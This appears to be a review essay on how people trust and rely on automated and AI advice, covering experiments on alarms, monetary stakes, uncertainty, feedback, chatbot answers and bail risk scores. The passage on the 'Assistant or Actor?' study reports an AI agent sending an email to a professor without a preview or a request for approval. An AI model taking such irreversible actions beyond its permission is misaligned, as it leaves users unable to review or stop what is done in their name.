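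The researchers used mediation analysis to find out what part trust played. Suppose people respond more often to an accurate alarm than to an inaccurate one. Accuracy may raise their trust, and trust may then make them respond, in which case trust mediates the effect. But people might also respond to the accuracy directly, with their trust rising too but not affecting their response. To separate these possibilities, a researcher checks whether accuracy predicts trust, and whether trust still predicts behaviour among people who experienced the same accuracy. If both hold, multiplying the strengths of the two links gives the part of the effect that passes through trust.

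As expected, false alarms affected compliance and misses affected reliance. Trust partly mediated the effect of false alarms on compliance, but the evidence favoured no mediation by trust for the effect of misses on reliance. Chancey and Handley conclude that the two behaviours do not reflect two types of trust.

The finding about risk comes from a more detailed analysis. Participants had rated three bases for trust in a machine, taken from Lee and See: what it does (performance), how it works (process) and why its designers built it (purpose). In the high-risk group, ratings of purpose partly mediated the effect of false alarms on compliance, and ratings of process partly mediated an effect on reliance. Neither result appeared in the low-risk group.

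The restriction to the high-risk group applies to particular components of trust, and which component mattered depended on the behaviour. Later researchers often go beyond this result by summarising it as proof that trust guides behaviour only under risk. The finding that process mediated an effect of false alarms on reliance is also odd, because false alarms had no overall effect on reliance. This can happen if another influence cancels the effect out, or if researchers test many paths and some reach significance by chance.

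It is not entirely clear which risk is supposed to matter. Chancey and Handley propose that trust mediates behaviour only when people have a clear choice and depending on the system carries some risk. *The Effects of Alarm System Errors on Dependence*, Chancey's (2016) dissertation on the same experiment, instead states the condition as a recognised risk of *not* depending on the system. The threat of a longer session can't distinguish the two, because it was the same for mistakes made by following the alarm as for mistakes made by ignoring it.

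#### Mediation in other alarm experiments

Other experiments don't fit the claim neatly. In *Is Operators' Compliance with Alarm Systems a Product of Rational Consideration?*, Wiczorek and Manzey had 56 people run a simulated chemical plant in which an alarm flagged faulty containers. Depending on the group, 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the alarms were genuine. Participants couldn't check the containers and could only order a repair or ignore the alarm. They first practised on 100 containers, with a sound marking each wrong response, and then estimated the alarm's reliability and rated their trust in it.

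Participants who thought the alarm more reliable responded to it more often (a correlation of 0.65) and tended to trust it more (0.30). Those who trusted it more also responded more often (0.35). A rough calculation from these correlations suggests that trust explains little of the link between perceived reliability and responding. Among people with the same view of the alarm's reliability, the link between trust and responding falls to about 0.17. Multiplying this by 0.30 gives 0.05 for the part that passes through trust, less than a tenth of the total association of 0.65. With 56 people, that is too little to distinguish from zero, and Wiczorek and Manzey report no mediation. Bustamante (2009) had earlier found little evidence of mediation in a similar analysis.

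Participants in Wiczorek and Manzey's experiment had money at stake. They gained two points for each correct response to a container and lost two for each wrong one, and their points determined a bonus of up to €8 on top of €7 in basic pay. Some researchers nevertheless count the experiment among those without risk, which would make it support the claim. But if a threatened delay is enough to make trust guide behaviour, a bonus that could exceed the basic pay should be enough too.

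The trust ratings offer a better explanation for the missing mediation. People trusted the alarm least when it was right half the time, and somewhat more when it was right only 10% of the time. Wiczorek and Manzey suggest that the ratings mainly reflected how predictable the alarm was. An alarm that is nearly always false is predictable, and the sensible response is to ignore it. High trust could therefore go with responding to nearly every alarm or to very few, and a linear analysis will miss this.

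Whether trust guided behaviour also depends on what one counts as trust. Perceived reliability predicted behaviour well. Lee and See treat beliefs about what a system can do as one basis of trust, so a researcher could count perceived reliability as part of trust and conclude that trust did guide behaviour. Wiczorek and Manzey instead treated perceived reliability and trust as separate, so the trust rating could explain only what people's beliefs about accuracy had not already explained.

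Their participants were not purely rational either. Gains and losses were equal, so to maximize their points they should have responded to every alarm they thought more than 50% likely to be genuine and ignored the rest, setting aside the time each repair took from their other task. They did respond to more than 90% of alarms when 70% or 90% were genuine. At the lower levels, however, they responded about as often as they thought the alarm was right, when they should usually have ignored it.

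An earlier experiment poses the opposite problem for the claim, because it shows that trust can account for part of an effect without any special threat. For a master's thesis, *The Role of Trust as a Mediator*, Chancey (2013) had 44 people use a similar flight simulator and alarm system. The thesis does not present risk as one of the things it varied. Trust partially mediated the effect of the system's characteristics on people's responses, but Chancey cautions against assuming that trust is the main influence, because other variables may predict those responses better.

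It is still plausible that risk strengthens the link between trust and behaviour. By the verification calculation, people on flat pay have no financial reason to check even a system they distrust. But finding mediation in a high-risk group and not in a low-risk group is weaker evidence than showing that the two groups differ. With 44 people in each group, researchers would have roughly an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the correlation between trust and behaviour were about zero in one group and 0.55 in the other. To detect a more realistic difference, such as 0.2 against 0.4, they would need about 325 people in each group.

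## Do real payoffs change how people rely on AI advice?

Most of the experiments on danger used stories, threats and simulations. Money is easier to work with because researchers can state exactly what a mistake costs and deduct it from the participant's pay. They can also ask participants to only imagine the money. Economists call the first kind of payoff real and the second hypothetical, and they compared the two long before anyone studied AI advice.

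### Where payment changes what people do

Camerer and Hogarth (1999), in *The effects of financial incentives in experiments*, reviewed 74 experiments that varied how much participants' pay depended on their performance. Most often, these incentives made no difference to average performance. They helped mainly in tasks where people do better by paying attention. In one experiment, participants studied 28 financial controls that an auditor might look for in a firm. Those who earned ten cents for each control they remembered, with a bonus for the best five, recalled 12.0 on average, compared with 9.8 for those on a flat fee. When participants only had to recognise the controls on a new list, the incentives hardly helped (16.3 against 15.8).

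Payment occasionally made people perform worse. Arkes, Dawes and Christensen showed participants the grades of 20 students and asked them to predict which students had won honours. The researchers gave them a simple formula that was right 70% of the time and warned them that it would be hard to beat. Participants with no money at stake generally used the formula and got 66% right, while those who earned ten cents per trial tended to abandon it and got 63% right.

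The formula was not an AI, but the situation is much like that in newer experiments on AI advice. Participants could not check a prediction before making it, so by the earlier calculation they should have followed whichever source they thought more accurate, whatever the payment. Camerer and Hogarth suggest that payment made people try harder, and that they did so by adding their own judgement to a formula that worked better without it. The difference is only three percentage points, but it illustrates how trying harder can make people more confident without making them more accurate.

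Money can also displace other motives. In a classic task, people bet repeatedly on whether a red or a green light will come on. If red comes on 60% of the time, they would win most by always betting on red, but they typically bet on it between 60% and 100% of the time. They bet on red more often when the payments are larger. Wiczorek and Manzey's participants, who responded to unreliable alarms about as often as they thought the alarms were right, may have been doing something similar. If so, a larger bonus might have changed their responses without changing their opinion of the alarm.

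People also misjudge what they would do with real money. In one of the reviewed studies, 31% of participants said they would buy a product such as a juicer or a calculator, but only 9% bought it when the offer was real. According to Camerer and Hogarth, people with little at stake claim to be more generous and more willing to take risks than they turn out to be.

In *Risk Aversion and Incentive Effects*, Holt and Laury (2002) measured how risk-taking differs between real and imagined payoffs. Participants chose ten times between a safe lottery, which paid $2.00 or $1.60, and a risky one, which paid $3.85 or $0.10. The chance of the higher prize rose from 10% in the first choice to 100% in the last. Someone who cared only about average winnings would choose the safe lottery four times and then switch. The researchers then multiplied the prizes by 20, 50 or 90, and either paid the larger prizes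 or only asked people to imagine them.

| Size of the prizes | Safe choices out of ten, hypothetical | Safe choices out of ten, real |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Not tested | 5.2 |
| 20 times larger | 4.9 | 6.0 |
| 50 times larger | 5.1 | 6.8 |
| 90 times larger | 5.3 | 7.2 |

People became much more cautious as the real prizes grew, but raising imaginary prizes to the same size had almost no effect. At the highest level, where the safe lottery guaranteed at least $144, six of the 18 participants refused any real chance of winning only $9, the risky lottery's lower prize.

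Participants who faced both versions always made the hypothetical choice first, so the order could have affected the results. The order probably doesn't explain the increase in caution, because people were about as cautious as at the start when they played for small prizes again at the end. Holt and Laury later published new data collected without this problem. Some experiments with more ordinary payments found little or no difference between paid and unpaid choices, so the gap may be large only when the prizes are large.

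These results matter for AI advice mainly when people have a safe option, such as checking the advice, refusing the loan or declining to answer. An experiment with imaginary stakes may therefore underestimate how often people would choose the safe option with their own money at risk.

### Experiments that varied the bonus

Kaur and colleagues found only a few papers on AI that varied participants' bonus to test its effect, and their results differ. Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach (2019), who studied how a model's stated accuracy affects trust, predicted that trust would depend on the amount at stake, but they found no such effect within the limited range of stakes they used. Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023), who studied the effort and benefits of checking an AI, found that rewards did affect overreliance, which means following the AI when it is wrong.

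The two results are compatible if people could check the AI's answers in one study but not the other, since the earlier calculation predicts that stakes change reliance only when people can check them. Finding no effect in a task without checking is therefore weak evidence about tasks that allow it.

### When people can decline to answer

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,508 people in total. Each participant answered six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated film *Momo*, and could always take the safe option of saying that they didn't know. The researchers chose details that people rarely write about online, so the language model they used almost always got them wrong. Some participants could see the model's answers and others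 could not. Within each group, half earned ten cents for every correct answer, lost ten cents for every wrong one, and received nothing for saying that they didn't know. For the other half, answers had no effect on pay.

| Experiment | AI advice | Declined, no stakes | Declined, with stakes | Correct, no stakes | Correct, with stakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First: stakes explained once | None | 17% | 21% | 28% | 33% |
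| | On request | 1% | 2% | 10% | 17% |
| Second: reminder at every question | None | 32% | 41% | 28% | 27% |
| | On request | 2% | 8% | 11% | 16% |
| Third: reminder at every question | None | 35% | 39% | 27% | 27% |
| | Shown automatically | 1% | 7% | 7% | 14% |

People with access to the AI almost never admitted that they didn't know, and money at stake changed this only slightly. But it did make them follow the AI less. They asked for advice on an average of 4.93 of the six questions instead of 5.44 in the first experiment, and 4.53 instead of 5.27 in the second. In the third, where they could not avoid seeing the advice, they still answered twice as many questions correctly when they had money at stake.

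Participants with money at stake more likely became more accurate because they rejected some advice they would otherwise have accepted than because they looked up the films elsewhere. Some may have looked them up, since Marcoccia and colleagues did not record whether participants did. But if money had prompted people to search the internet, those without AI advice should have improved too, and in the second and third experiments they didn't.

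The verification threshold explains why so few would have searched. A right answer earned 20 cents more than a wrong one. For someone who values her time at $12 an hour, a one-minute search costs 20 cents, so she could never come out ahead. A 15-second search would cost five cents and be worthwhile only if she gave the AI less than a 75% chance of being right. In the first experiment, people with AI advice and money at stake rated their confidence in their answers at 73.5 out of 100 on average, so even a 15-second search was barely worthwhile for a typical participant.

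Under the payment rule, answering also pays better than declining (saying "I don't know") whenever a person is more than 50% sure. Most people with the AI's advice evidently felt surer than that. Those without advice rated their confidence at only 37.7 on average but declined just 21% of the time, which suggests that they guessed too often. Both groups did worse than if they had declined every question, which would have cost them nothing. By the payment rule, people lost an average of between 0.5 and 1.3 cents per question without the AI and at least six cents with it.

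Marcoccia and colleagues argue that participants can't have been sensibly delegating to a reliable tool, because the advice was usually wrong. But participants didn't know that, and whether following advice is sensible depends on what a person can know at the time. Newer models that the researchers tried often answered five of the six questions correctly, so regular users of AI tools had some reason to expect good answers about films. The experiments show that people with money at stake still accepted many wrong answers, but can't show how people would respond if they had learned the AI's error rate.

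The researchers had also predicted that stakes would make people decline more often, and that AI access would weaken this effect. They found no clear sign of weakening in any of the three experiments. In the second experiment, for example, stakes raised the share of declined questions from 32% to 41% without the AI and from 2% to 8% with it. Because declining was so rare in the AI groups, however, the comparison depends on the measure. The increase with the AI was smaller in percentage points, but people declined four times as often.

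### A larger bonus and a more serious disease

*Raising the Stakes* (Johnson, 2025) combined money with a story. Online participants diagnosed virtual creatures made of eight blocks from simulated X-rays. A creature had an invented bone disease if it showed at least two of the assigned symptoms. Participants first judged 40 X-rays alone, then the same 40 in a different order with an AI that was right on 28.

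One group heard that the disease was mild and that they would receive a £1.50 bonus, which would shrink if their accuracy fell below 75%. The other group heard that the disease was life-threatening, that the treatment was invasive, and that they would receive a £4.50 bonus, which would shrink if their accuracy fell below 90%. Johnson ended up paying everyone the full £4.50, so the stakes existed only in participants' expectations.

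Johnson expected the second group to take more time, rely less on wrong advice, make more accurate diagnoses and trust the AI less. They took longer with the AI's help, but they followed its wrong advice more often. Their diagnoses were no more accurate, and the median trust rating was 3.38 out of 5 in both groups.

The verification threshold would have predicted the extra time but not the extra mistakes. Participants could check the AI's advice by examining the X-ray more closely or consulting the downloadable tutorial. But the threshold assumes that a check reveals the truth, and a closer look may have left participants as uncertain as before. Those who couldn't decide on their own may have deferred to the AI because they feared losing the bonus.

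That explanation is plausible, but the evidence is weak. Only 52 people remained after exclusions, and the difference in overreliance barely reached statistical significance. Johnson reports a significant difference of 0.44 standard deviations in decision time, but with groups of 24 and 28, that difference would normally give a p-value of about 0.12. It is also unclear whether the second group felt that more was at stake. Participants rated the importance of their diagnoses after the task, and the median was 5 out of 5 in both groups.

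Another complication is that a larger bonus doesn't always put more money on each decision. If the bonus fell evenly to nothing between the two limits Johnson gives for each group, the low-stakes group gained 25 pence for each correct diagnosis from the 25th to the 30th, and the high-stakes group gained 75 pence for each one from the 31st to the 36th. Someone who copied the AI would have got 28 right, so one more correct diagnosis would have earned them 25 pence in the low-stakes group and nothing in the high-stakes group. Participants may not have thought about the bonus in these terms.

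Johnson also concludes that people under high stakes increasingly deferred to wrong advice the longer they took, but the published estimates show only that extra time didn't help them. In the low-stakes group, people who took longer were more likely to stick to a correct first answer when the AI disagreed (an odds ratio of 3.09). The adjustment for high stakes (0.32) almost exactly cancels this benefit. People also chose how long to take, and they probably took longer over X-rays they found difficult.

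### Stakes that exist only in the scenario

Many newer AI systems do more than give advice. An AI agent can search files, send messages and run commands on a user's computer, so a mistake may take effect before the user notices it. In *Assistant or Actor?*, Pochampally, An and Chen (2026) had 20 computer science students complete five everyday tasks with an AI agent called OpenClaw. The tasks differed in how serious a mistake would be and whether it could be undone. The stakes were hypothetical, since the students received $20 regardless of the outcome and worked with invented documents and a test email account.

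After each task, the students rated the agent from 1 to 5. The table gives the averages.

| Task | Described stakes | Success | Trust | The agent should ask before acting | Need to check the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find a tuition payment deadline | Low | 4.80 | 3.90 | 2.85 | 3.45 |
| Write and send an email to a professor | Moderate | 3.70 | 3.10 | 4.65 | 3.80 |
| Compare three internship offers | Moderate | 4.70 | 3.95 | 2.50 | 3.65 |
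| Plan a two-day schedule | Low | 4.30 | 3.85 | 2.55 | 3.15 |
| Check which assignment file to submit | High | 4.80 | 3.80 | 2.40 | 3.35 |

The students trusted the agent least with the email, even though submitting the wrong assignment would have been more serious. Pochampally and colleagues conclude that people withdraw trust because an action is irreversible and visible to others, rather than because the stakes are high. They acknowledge that the two tasks differ in several ways and that their design can't separate the effects of those differences.

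Irreversibility is a weak explanation because the researchers classified both the email and the submission check as irreversible. The tasks differ more clearly in who took the last step. In the submission check, the agent only identified the assignment file, so the student could still open it before submitting anything. The agent sent the email without a preview, and all 20 students mentioned this when the researchers asked what had been confusing or risky. One had told the agent to send the email but still thought it should have stopped for a review first.

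The verification threshold fits this difference well. Reading an email takes a student perhaps 30 seconds, which is worth ten cents at $12 an hour. If she would pay $10 to avoid sending a professor a bad email, she should read it first unless she is more than 99% sure that it is fine. So almost everyone should want the chance to check, including people who think highly of the agent. With the assignment file, students could check even if the agent didn't ask them to.

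The calculation fits the ratings in the last column less well. It predicts that students would feel the strongest need to check the assignment file, since a mistake there would have the worst consequences, but these ratings did not differ significantly between tasks. This may be because nobody was going to submit the file for a grade. Several students wrote that they would double-check such a file themselves, but this is easy to say when nothing is at stake.

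It is also unclear why trust fell. The students rated the agent after it had sent the email, so they were responding to its action as well as to the risk. They also thought it had done the job less successfully (3.70, against at least 4.30 for every other task). Pochampally and colleagues emphasise that students felt "delegation regret" about the agent's action even when they thought the email was good. In Mayer and colleagues' terms, people might lose trust in an agent that does competent work but oversteps its permission because they doubt its integrity rather than its ability. To find out whether the risk itself lowers trust, researchers would need to ask about trust before the agent acts, or have it ask permission in some sessions and not in others.

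### Why higher payments often change little

When an experiment finds that stakes make no difference, the simplest explanation is that they were too small. The total bonus can make the stakes look larger than they are, because participants decide one case at a time. One study in Kaur and colleagues' review paid $1 if a single, randomly selected prediction was correct. If a participant makes 20 predictions under this rule, each additional correct prediction adds five cents to her expected bonus. At $12 an hour, 30 seconds of her time is worth ten cents, so a 30-second check isn't worthwhile even if she is certain that the AI is wrong.

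Participants may also forget about the money. In their first experiment, Marcoccia and colleagues explained the payment rule only at the start, and stakes did not significantly change how often people declined to answer. In the second, they added a reminder at every question, and stakes did have a significant effect. But they also stopped asking people to rate their confidence, so the reminders may not have been the only cause.

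Offering more money doesn't always improve performance. Camerer and Hogarth found that introducing a small payment affected performance more often than raising an existing one. In *Cognitive Biases*, Enke, Gneezy and colleagues tested much larger sums with 1,236 college students in Nairobi. Some students earned nothing for good answers, some earned the usual laboratory rates, and some could earn 100 times those rates, which was more than a month's income. The researchers tested for four well-known reasoning errors, including anchoring, in which people's estimates drift towards a number they have just seen. Students took 40% longer when the stakes were very high, but they performed only slightly better or no better.

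These students were clearly trying, but trying harder did not tell them how to reason correctly. Camerer and Hogarth similarly compare skills to a carpenter's tools, since someone who lacks the right one gains little from working harder. They also argue that experience can improve performance as much as money can, citing an estimate that one previous session of practice brought people's auction bids about as close to the theoretical prediction as multiplying the payment by ten. Doubling the bonus will probably not teach a lay participant what a suspicious loan application looks like. Tasks can also be too easy for money to matter. In one memory experiment, people's pupils widened when they could earn more, a sign of greater effort, but they already got 88% of answers right for a small payment and did no better for a larger one.

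Researchers who measure only accuracy can't tell why a bonus failed to improve it. If participants spend longer on each decision or check the AI more often without becoming more accurate, the bonus was large enough to affect them, and the task was probably too hard or the checks uninformative. If time, checking and accuracy all stay the same, the bonus may have been too small, participants may already have been doing their best, or they may have had no way to check the advice.

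## Does uncertainty affect trust separately from the stakes?

A larger bonus gives participants more to lose without changing how hard the question is to answer. Researchers can also keep the payment the same and make the right answer harder to know.

### What a participant may not know

A loan officer reviewing an AI's recommendation may be uncertain about three things. She doesn't know whether the borrower will repay, which is uncertainty about the world. She may not know how often the AI is right, which is uncertainty about the system. She may also not know how well she judges applications herself.

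Different kinds of uncertainty don't always go together. Someone who has seen the AI's record on thousands of loans knows how reliable it is, but still can't tell whether this borrower will repay. In a laboratory task with old loans, the borrower repaid or defaulted years ago, but the participant is as unsure as if the loan were new. People can also misjudge their own ability. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) first tested 30 two-option questions on 90 students. The students got 47% right, slightly worse than guessing, but rated their confidence at 64% on average.

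People sometimes don't know the odds, which economists call ambiguity. Suppose a lender can use one of two AI systems. The first was right on 700 of its last 1,000 loans. The second is new and has been right on seven out of ten. Her best estimate is that each has a 70% chance of being right about the next loan, but she is much less sure of that estimate for the second system. One more error would lower the first system's record to 69.9% and the second's to about 64%. If an unfamiliar AI fails early in an experiment, participants' trust should therefore drop much further than it would with a system they knew well.

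### Four combinations of stakes and uncertainty

Under Lee and See's definition, trust needs both uncertainty and something to lose. The table applies this to a participant who assesses a loan with an AI's help. "Certain" means she already knows whether the borrower repaid.

| | Outcome certain | Outcome uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| High stakes ($50 for a right answer) | Trust is not possible. She can collect the $50 without the AI. | Trust is possible. If she follows bad advice, she loses $50. |
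| Low stakes (five cents for a right answer) | Trust is not possible, for the same reason. | Trust is possible, but she has so little to lose that she may not think about it. With flat pay, it is not possible. |

A participant who already knows the answer doesn't have to depend on the AI to do the task. She may still have an opinion about how the AI would do on other loans, and a questionnaire could record it.

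Researchers who study uncertainty vary its level rather than eliminate it, because participants who knew the answer would have no reason to consult an AI.

### A trip today or a trip in two weeks

Salimzadeh, He and Gadiraju (2024) made this comparison in *Dealing with Uncertainty*. Their 258 online participants had to find the route that took the least time and money. Half had a diagnostic task, where the answer already exists and people have the information to work it out. They planned an immediate trip and saw exact values for conditions such as traffic. The other half had a prognostic task, where people must predict the future from incomplete information. They planned a trip two weeks away and saw ranges, estimates and probabilities.

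Participants earned £8 an hour plus 20 pence for each correct answer, so the stakes were the same for everyone. Each participant planned three trips. For each trip, they chose a route alone, then saw the AI's recommendation and chose again. The AI was wrong on one of the three trips. The researchers also varied the task's complexity by giving participants four, eight or twelve features to consider.

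| | Trip now | Trip in two weeks | 4 features | 8 features | 12 features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct final choices | 72% | 60% | 79% | 58% | 61% |
| Switched to the AI's route after disagreeing | 22% | 31% | 18% | 26% | 34% |
| Corrected a wrong choice when the AI was right | 27% | 38% | 22% | 33% | 43% |
| Kept a right choice when the AI was wrong | 50% | 40% | 64% | 34% | 38% |

Participants switched to the AI's route more often when the trip was in the future, but their trust did not differ significantly between the two kinds of trip on any part of the questionnaire. This makes sense if uncertainty lowered their confidence in their own judgement without raising their opinion of the AI. By the earlier calculation, people who can't check advice should follow it when they think the AI is more likely to be right than they are. Salimzadeh and colleagues also suggest that participants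 were less confident in their own judgement, but they did not measure confidence.

Whether uncertainty increased reliance depends on the measure. Participants' final choices matched the AI's recommendation less often for the future trip (54%) than for the present one (60%). They switched to its recommendation more often for the future trip, but they also disagreed with it more often at first. If nobody abandoned a route that the AI supported, these averages imply that first choices matched the AI's about 49% of the time for the present trip and 33% for the future one. In *When in Doubt!*, Salimzadeh and Gadiraju (2024) studied 256 people planning trips in pairs. Pairs who saw ranges and probabilities also disagreed with the AI more, and they were less accurate and took longer to discuss its advice.

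Salimzadeh and colleagues' figures only weakly support their conclusion that people rely on AI too heavily in uncertain tasks. Participants planning the future trip accepted more correct advice. They also seemed to resist wrong advice less often (40% of the time, compared with 50%), but this difference was not statistically significant. They got 60% right, and would have got 67% by copying the AI every time. Participants with exact information did better than the AI.

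The result for trust is useful but not conclusive. With about 129 people in each half, the study had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of roughly 0.35 standard deviations, so it could have missed a smaller one. Participants also received only three recommendations, which gave them little basis for changing their minds about the AI. The future trip came with both ranges and stated probabilities, so the experiment can't separate the effect of ambiguity from that of ordinary risk.

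### Complexity

A task can be complex without being uncertain. A traveller who knows the exact fare, length and travel time of every route may still struggle to compare the routes. *Dealing with Uncertainty* found much the same pattern for complexity as for uncertainty. People given twelve route features switched to the AI's route almost twice as often as people given four, but the number of features had no significant effect on trust.

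Complexity and uncertainty were not manipulated entirely separately, because the more complex tasks had a larger share of features that change over time, such as traffic. Uncertainty made people worse at choosing correctly after they had disagreed with the AI when tasks had four or eight features, but better when tasks had twelve. Salimzadeh and colleagues suggest that the hardest version overwhelmed people, who then followed the AI. That would have improved their results, since the AI was right more often than they were.

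Comparing studies makes it hard to separate these effects. In *A Missing Piece in the Puzzle* (2023), the same three researchers reviewed 127 papers on decisions made with AI and found that most tasks required people to consider a small or moderate number of facts. The highly complex tasks generally involved more risk and required expertise. If people rely on an AI more when diagnosing a disease than when choosing a film, the reason could be the complexity, the stakes or their own lack of knowledge.

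### Why uncertainty can put people off algorithms

Uncertainty can also turn people away from an algorithm. *People Reject Algorithms in Uncertain Decision Domains*, by Dietvorst and Bharti, reports nine studies with 4,820 people. In unpredictable domains, people tended to favour riskier methods, such as human judgement, even though these often performed worse.

Their explanation is that each additional unit of error bothers people less than the one before. Suppose someone's disappointment grows with the square root of the error. An algorithm that is always off by 4 points causes a disappointment of 2. A human forecaster who is exactly right half the time and off by 9 points the other half has a larger average error (4.5) but causes an average disappointment of only 1.5. According to Chicago Booth's account of this research, *What Are Human Rights in an A.I. World?*, people will accept a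 higher chance of very bad forecasts in exchange for a higher chance of very good ones.

This doesn't contradict the trip experiment, where a route was either right or wrong. A near miss earned nothing, so participants had no reason to gamble on being almost perfect. But the finding does mean that a person can reject an algorithm without distrusting it. She may agree that it makes smaller errors on average and still prefer the forecaster who is sometimes exactly right.

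### When participants learn the AI's accuracy

Uncertainty about the system is the easiest kind to remove, because an experimenter only has to tell participants the right answer after each decision. Jones and colleagues tested how much this matters for advice from language models. Participants answered the 30 questions, then discussed five of them with an AI assistant for up to five minutes each and could change their answers. In the first four conversations, the assistant argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. The fifth conversation tested how much people relied on it after that experience. The table shows how often the assistant persuaded people.

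| Assistant's record | Right answer shown after each conversation | No feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Always right | 67% | 38% |
| Always wrong | 21% | 48% |

Without feedback, people did not learn to discount an assistant that had misled them every time. The questions were too hard for them to spot the errors themselves. The first two experiments tested students with and without feedback separately, but the third varied feedback within one experiment and produced the same result.

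Feedback changes the participants' task. Suppose a participant starts out as confident in an AI as if it had been right on seven of ten earlier questions. After four confirmed errors, she should put its accuracy at 7 out of 14, which is no better than guessing on a two-option question. After many more errors, she should do the opposite of what it recommends, because an assistant that is always wrong about two options is as informative as one that is always right. Wiczorek and Manzey's participants, who got feedback while they practised with their alarm, were in a similar position.

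Jones and colleagues found some support for this interpretation. In their third experiment, some participants saw only a one-line answer from the assistant instead of having a conversation with it. A good record did not increase reliance on the conversational assistant significantly more than on the one-line answer, so people may just have learned how often a signal was correct. That can't be the whole explanation, because in the fourth experiment a good record increased reliance on AI assistants more than on human advisers.

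A task with known answers and instant feedback partly measures how fast people learn. It may still meet the conditions in Lee and See's definition of trust, since people who know the odds can still lose. But after enough trials, everyone's estimate of the model's accuracy will be close to the true figure, and their trust ratings will mostly reflect that estimate. Yin and colleagues' study of accuracy and trust fits this account. *I know it's not right, but that's what it said to do* (Lit, Crowder and colleagues, 2025) summarises the study as finding that a model's advertised accuracy affected people much less once they had seen its actual accuracy.

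Feedback can reduce people's uncertainty about an algorithm and still lead them to a worse choice. In five studies by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2014), participants who had watched an algorithm make forecasts were less confident in it, and less likely to stake their payment on it, than participants who hadn't. This was true even when they had seen it outperform a human.

#### Delayed feedback

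Outside the laboratory, feedback often comes late. A loan officer has made hundreds of other decisions by the time a borrower defaults. Parakh and Feigh (2026), in *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback*, studied a much shorter delay. They analysed data from 26 people who commanded five aircraft in a naval game. Once a minute, one AI adviser recommended how many aircraft to use for defence and another recommended how many to use for attack. Each decision affected the rest of the game, which lasted up to seven minutes. Participants earned $15 to $25, depending on their performance.

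Participants changed their strategy more after bad results than after good ones. They often blamed the wrong adviser, so their changes had little to do with what had gone wrong. It is unclear whether the delay caused this confusion, because no game gave immediate feedback for comparison. Having two advisers could have caused it on its own. To find out how delay affects trust, researchers would need to give people the same advice and the same eventual results, and vary only when they see the results.

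### Answers that users cannot easily check

*Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026) points out that much of the research uses tasks with a verifiable right answer and a specific recommendation to accept or reject. But people often ask chatbots about things they don't know well enough to judge, and nobody later tells them whether the answer was right.

Lit and colleagues recreated this situation with 15 people who configured the security settings of a Windows computer with a chatbot's help and no internet access. The chatbot gave good advice for the first three tasks and, without warning, bad advice for the last two. Eight people followed all the bad advice, four followed some of it and three followed none. They were most suspicious of advice to leave the computer unencrypted or turn off the screen lock, which conflicted with what they knew. They generally accepted advice to run several antivirus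 programs at once, because the chatbot's reason, that one program might catch what another missed, matched what they already believed. The sample is small, and the computer was a virtual machine whose settings couldn't hurt anyone. But the stakes were the same for everyone, so differences between the tasks more likely reflect how well people could judge the advice.

Explanations don't reliably solve this problem. In *You Can Only Verify When You Know the Answer*, Zhang, Buchner and colleagues (2024) tested 200 people and found that explanations reduced reliance on wrong advice when decisions were easy. The benefit disappeared as decisions got harder, and for the hardest ones explanations may have increased overreliance. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) tested 308 people and found that explanations increased reliance on both right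 and wrong answers from a language model. People relied less on wrong answers when the model gave sources, which let them check an answer against something other than the model's own text.

Trust and reliance sometimes rise together. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) compared tools for checking AI answers against a PDF document. People who also received an explanation written by a language model accepted more answers and trusted the AI more than people who had only the document. One interpretation in the paper is that people accepted more answers first, and inferred from this that the AI was accurate. If that is right, reliance can produce trust when people have no other evidence of accuracy, and a high trust rating may mostly reflect how often they have agreed with the AI.

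Users say that both stakes and uncertainty affect whether they check a chatbot's answer. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), 11% said they never check. One participant was more likely to check when an error would matter more, when the answer seemed illogical, and when they couldn't judge it from their own knowledge. But someone who knows little about a subject is also less likely to notice that an answer is illogical. These are accounts of what people think they do, and *Verification Without Distrust* (2026) observes that the research it covers has not directly tested whether trust reduces checking in everyday chatbot use. It also suggests that people may check chatbots out of habit, however much they trust them, because looking up a fact or asking again takes little time.

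Some users, such as blind people who ask an AI to describe a photograph, can't check the answer themselves. In *Say It My Way* (2026), participants compared answers from different apps when accuracy was important. This helps only if the apps make different mistakes. If two apps misread a blurred label in the same way, their agreement will make the user more confident in a wrong answer.

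## Do laboratory findings hold where the consequences are real?

A judge who sets bail can put a person in jail, and a hotline worker who dismisses a call can leave a child in danger. Researchers have recorded how people in these jobs use software that estimates risk, and have asked online volunteers to make similar judgements. Most of the tools are scoring formulas rather than chatbots, and most of the studies date from before 2025.

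### Bail decisions online and in court

After someone is arrested in the United States, a court decides whether to release them until trial. Many courts use a risk assessment, a formula that uses mostly age and criminal record to estimate how likely the person is to miss a court date or be arrested again.

Green and Chen (2019), in *Disparate Interactions*, had 554 online workers estimate this risk for real past defendants. Each worker read 25 short profiles and chose a probability between 0% and 100%, in steps of ten. A randomly chosen 304 of them also saw a risk assessment's estimate. Everyone earned $2, plus up to eight cents per estimate, depending on accuracy.

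Green and Chen measured the score's influence by comparing the average estimates that people with and without the score gave for the same defendant. Suppose people without the score put the risk at 30%, the score is 50%, and people who see it answer 42%. Their answer is 12 of the 20 points closer to the score, so the influence is 0.6. The average influence in the experiment was 0.61, so people gave the score more weight than their own judgement.

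*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) offers a close comparison from a court in Dane County, Wisconsin. It describes what the researchers believe was the first randomised trial of risk scores with a real judge. Clerks gave the judge the scores and a recommendation only if the case number ended in an even digit. The judge could ignore the recommendation, which was either cash bail or a "signature bond" that lets people go free on a written promise to return.

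The clerks calculated the recommendation for every case, so researchers could also see how often the judge agreed with advice the judge never saw. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, report these figures for 1,891 cases:

| Judge's decision and recommendation | Judge did not see it | Judge saw it |
|---|---|---|
| Both signature bond | 54.1% | 57.3% |
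| Both cash bail | 15.8% | 18.2% |
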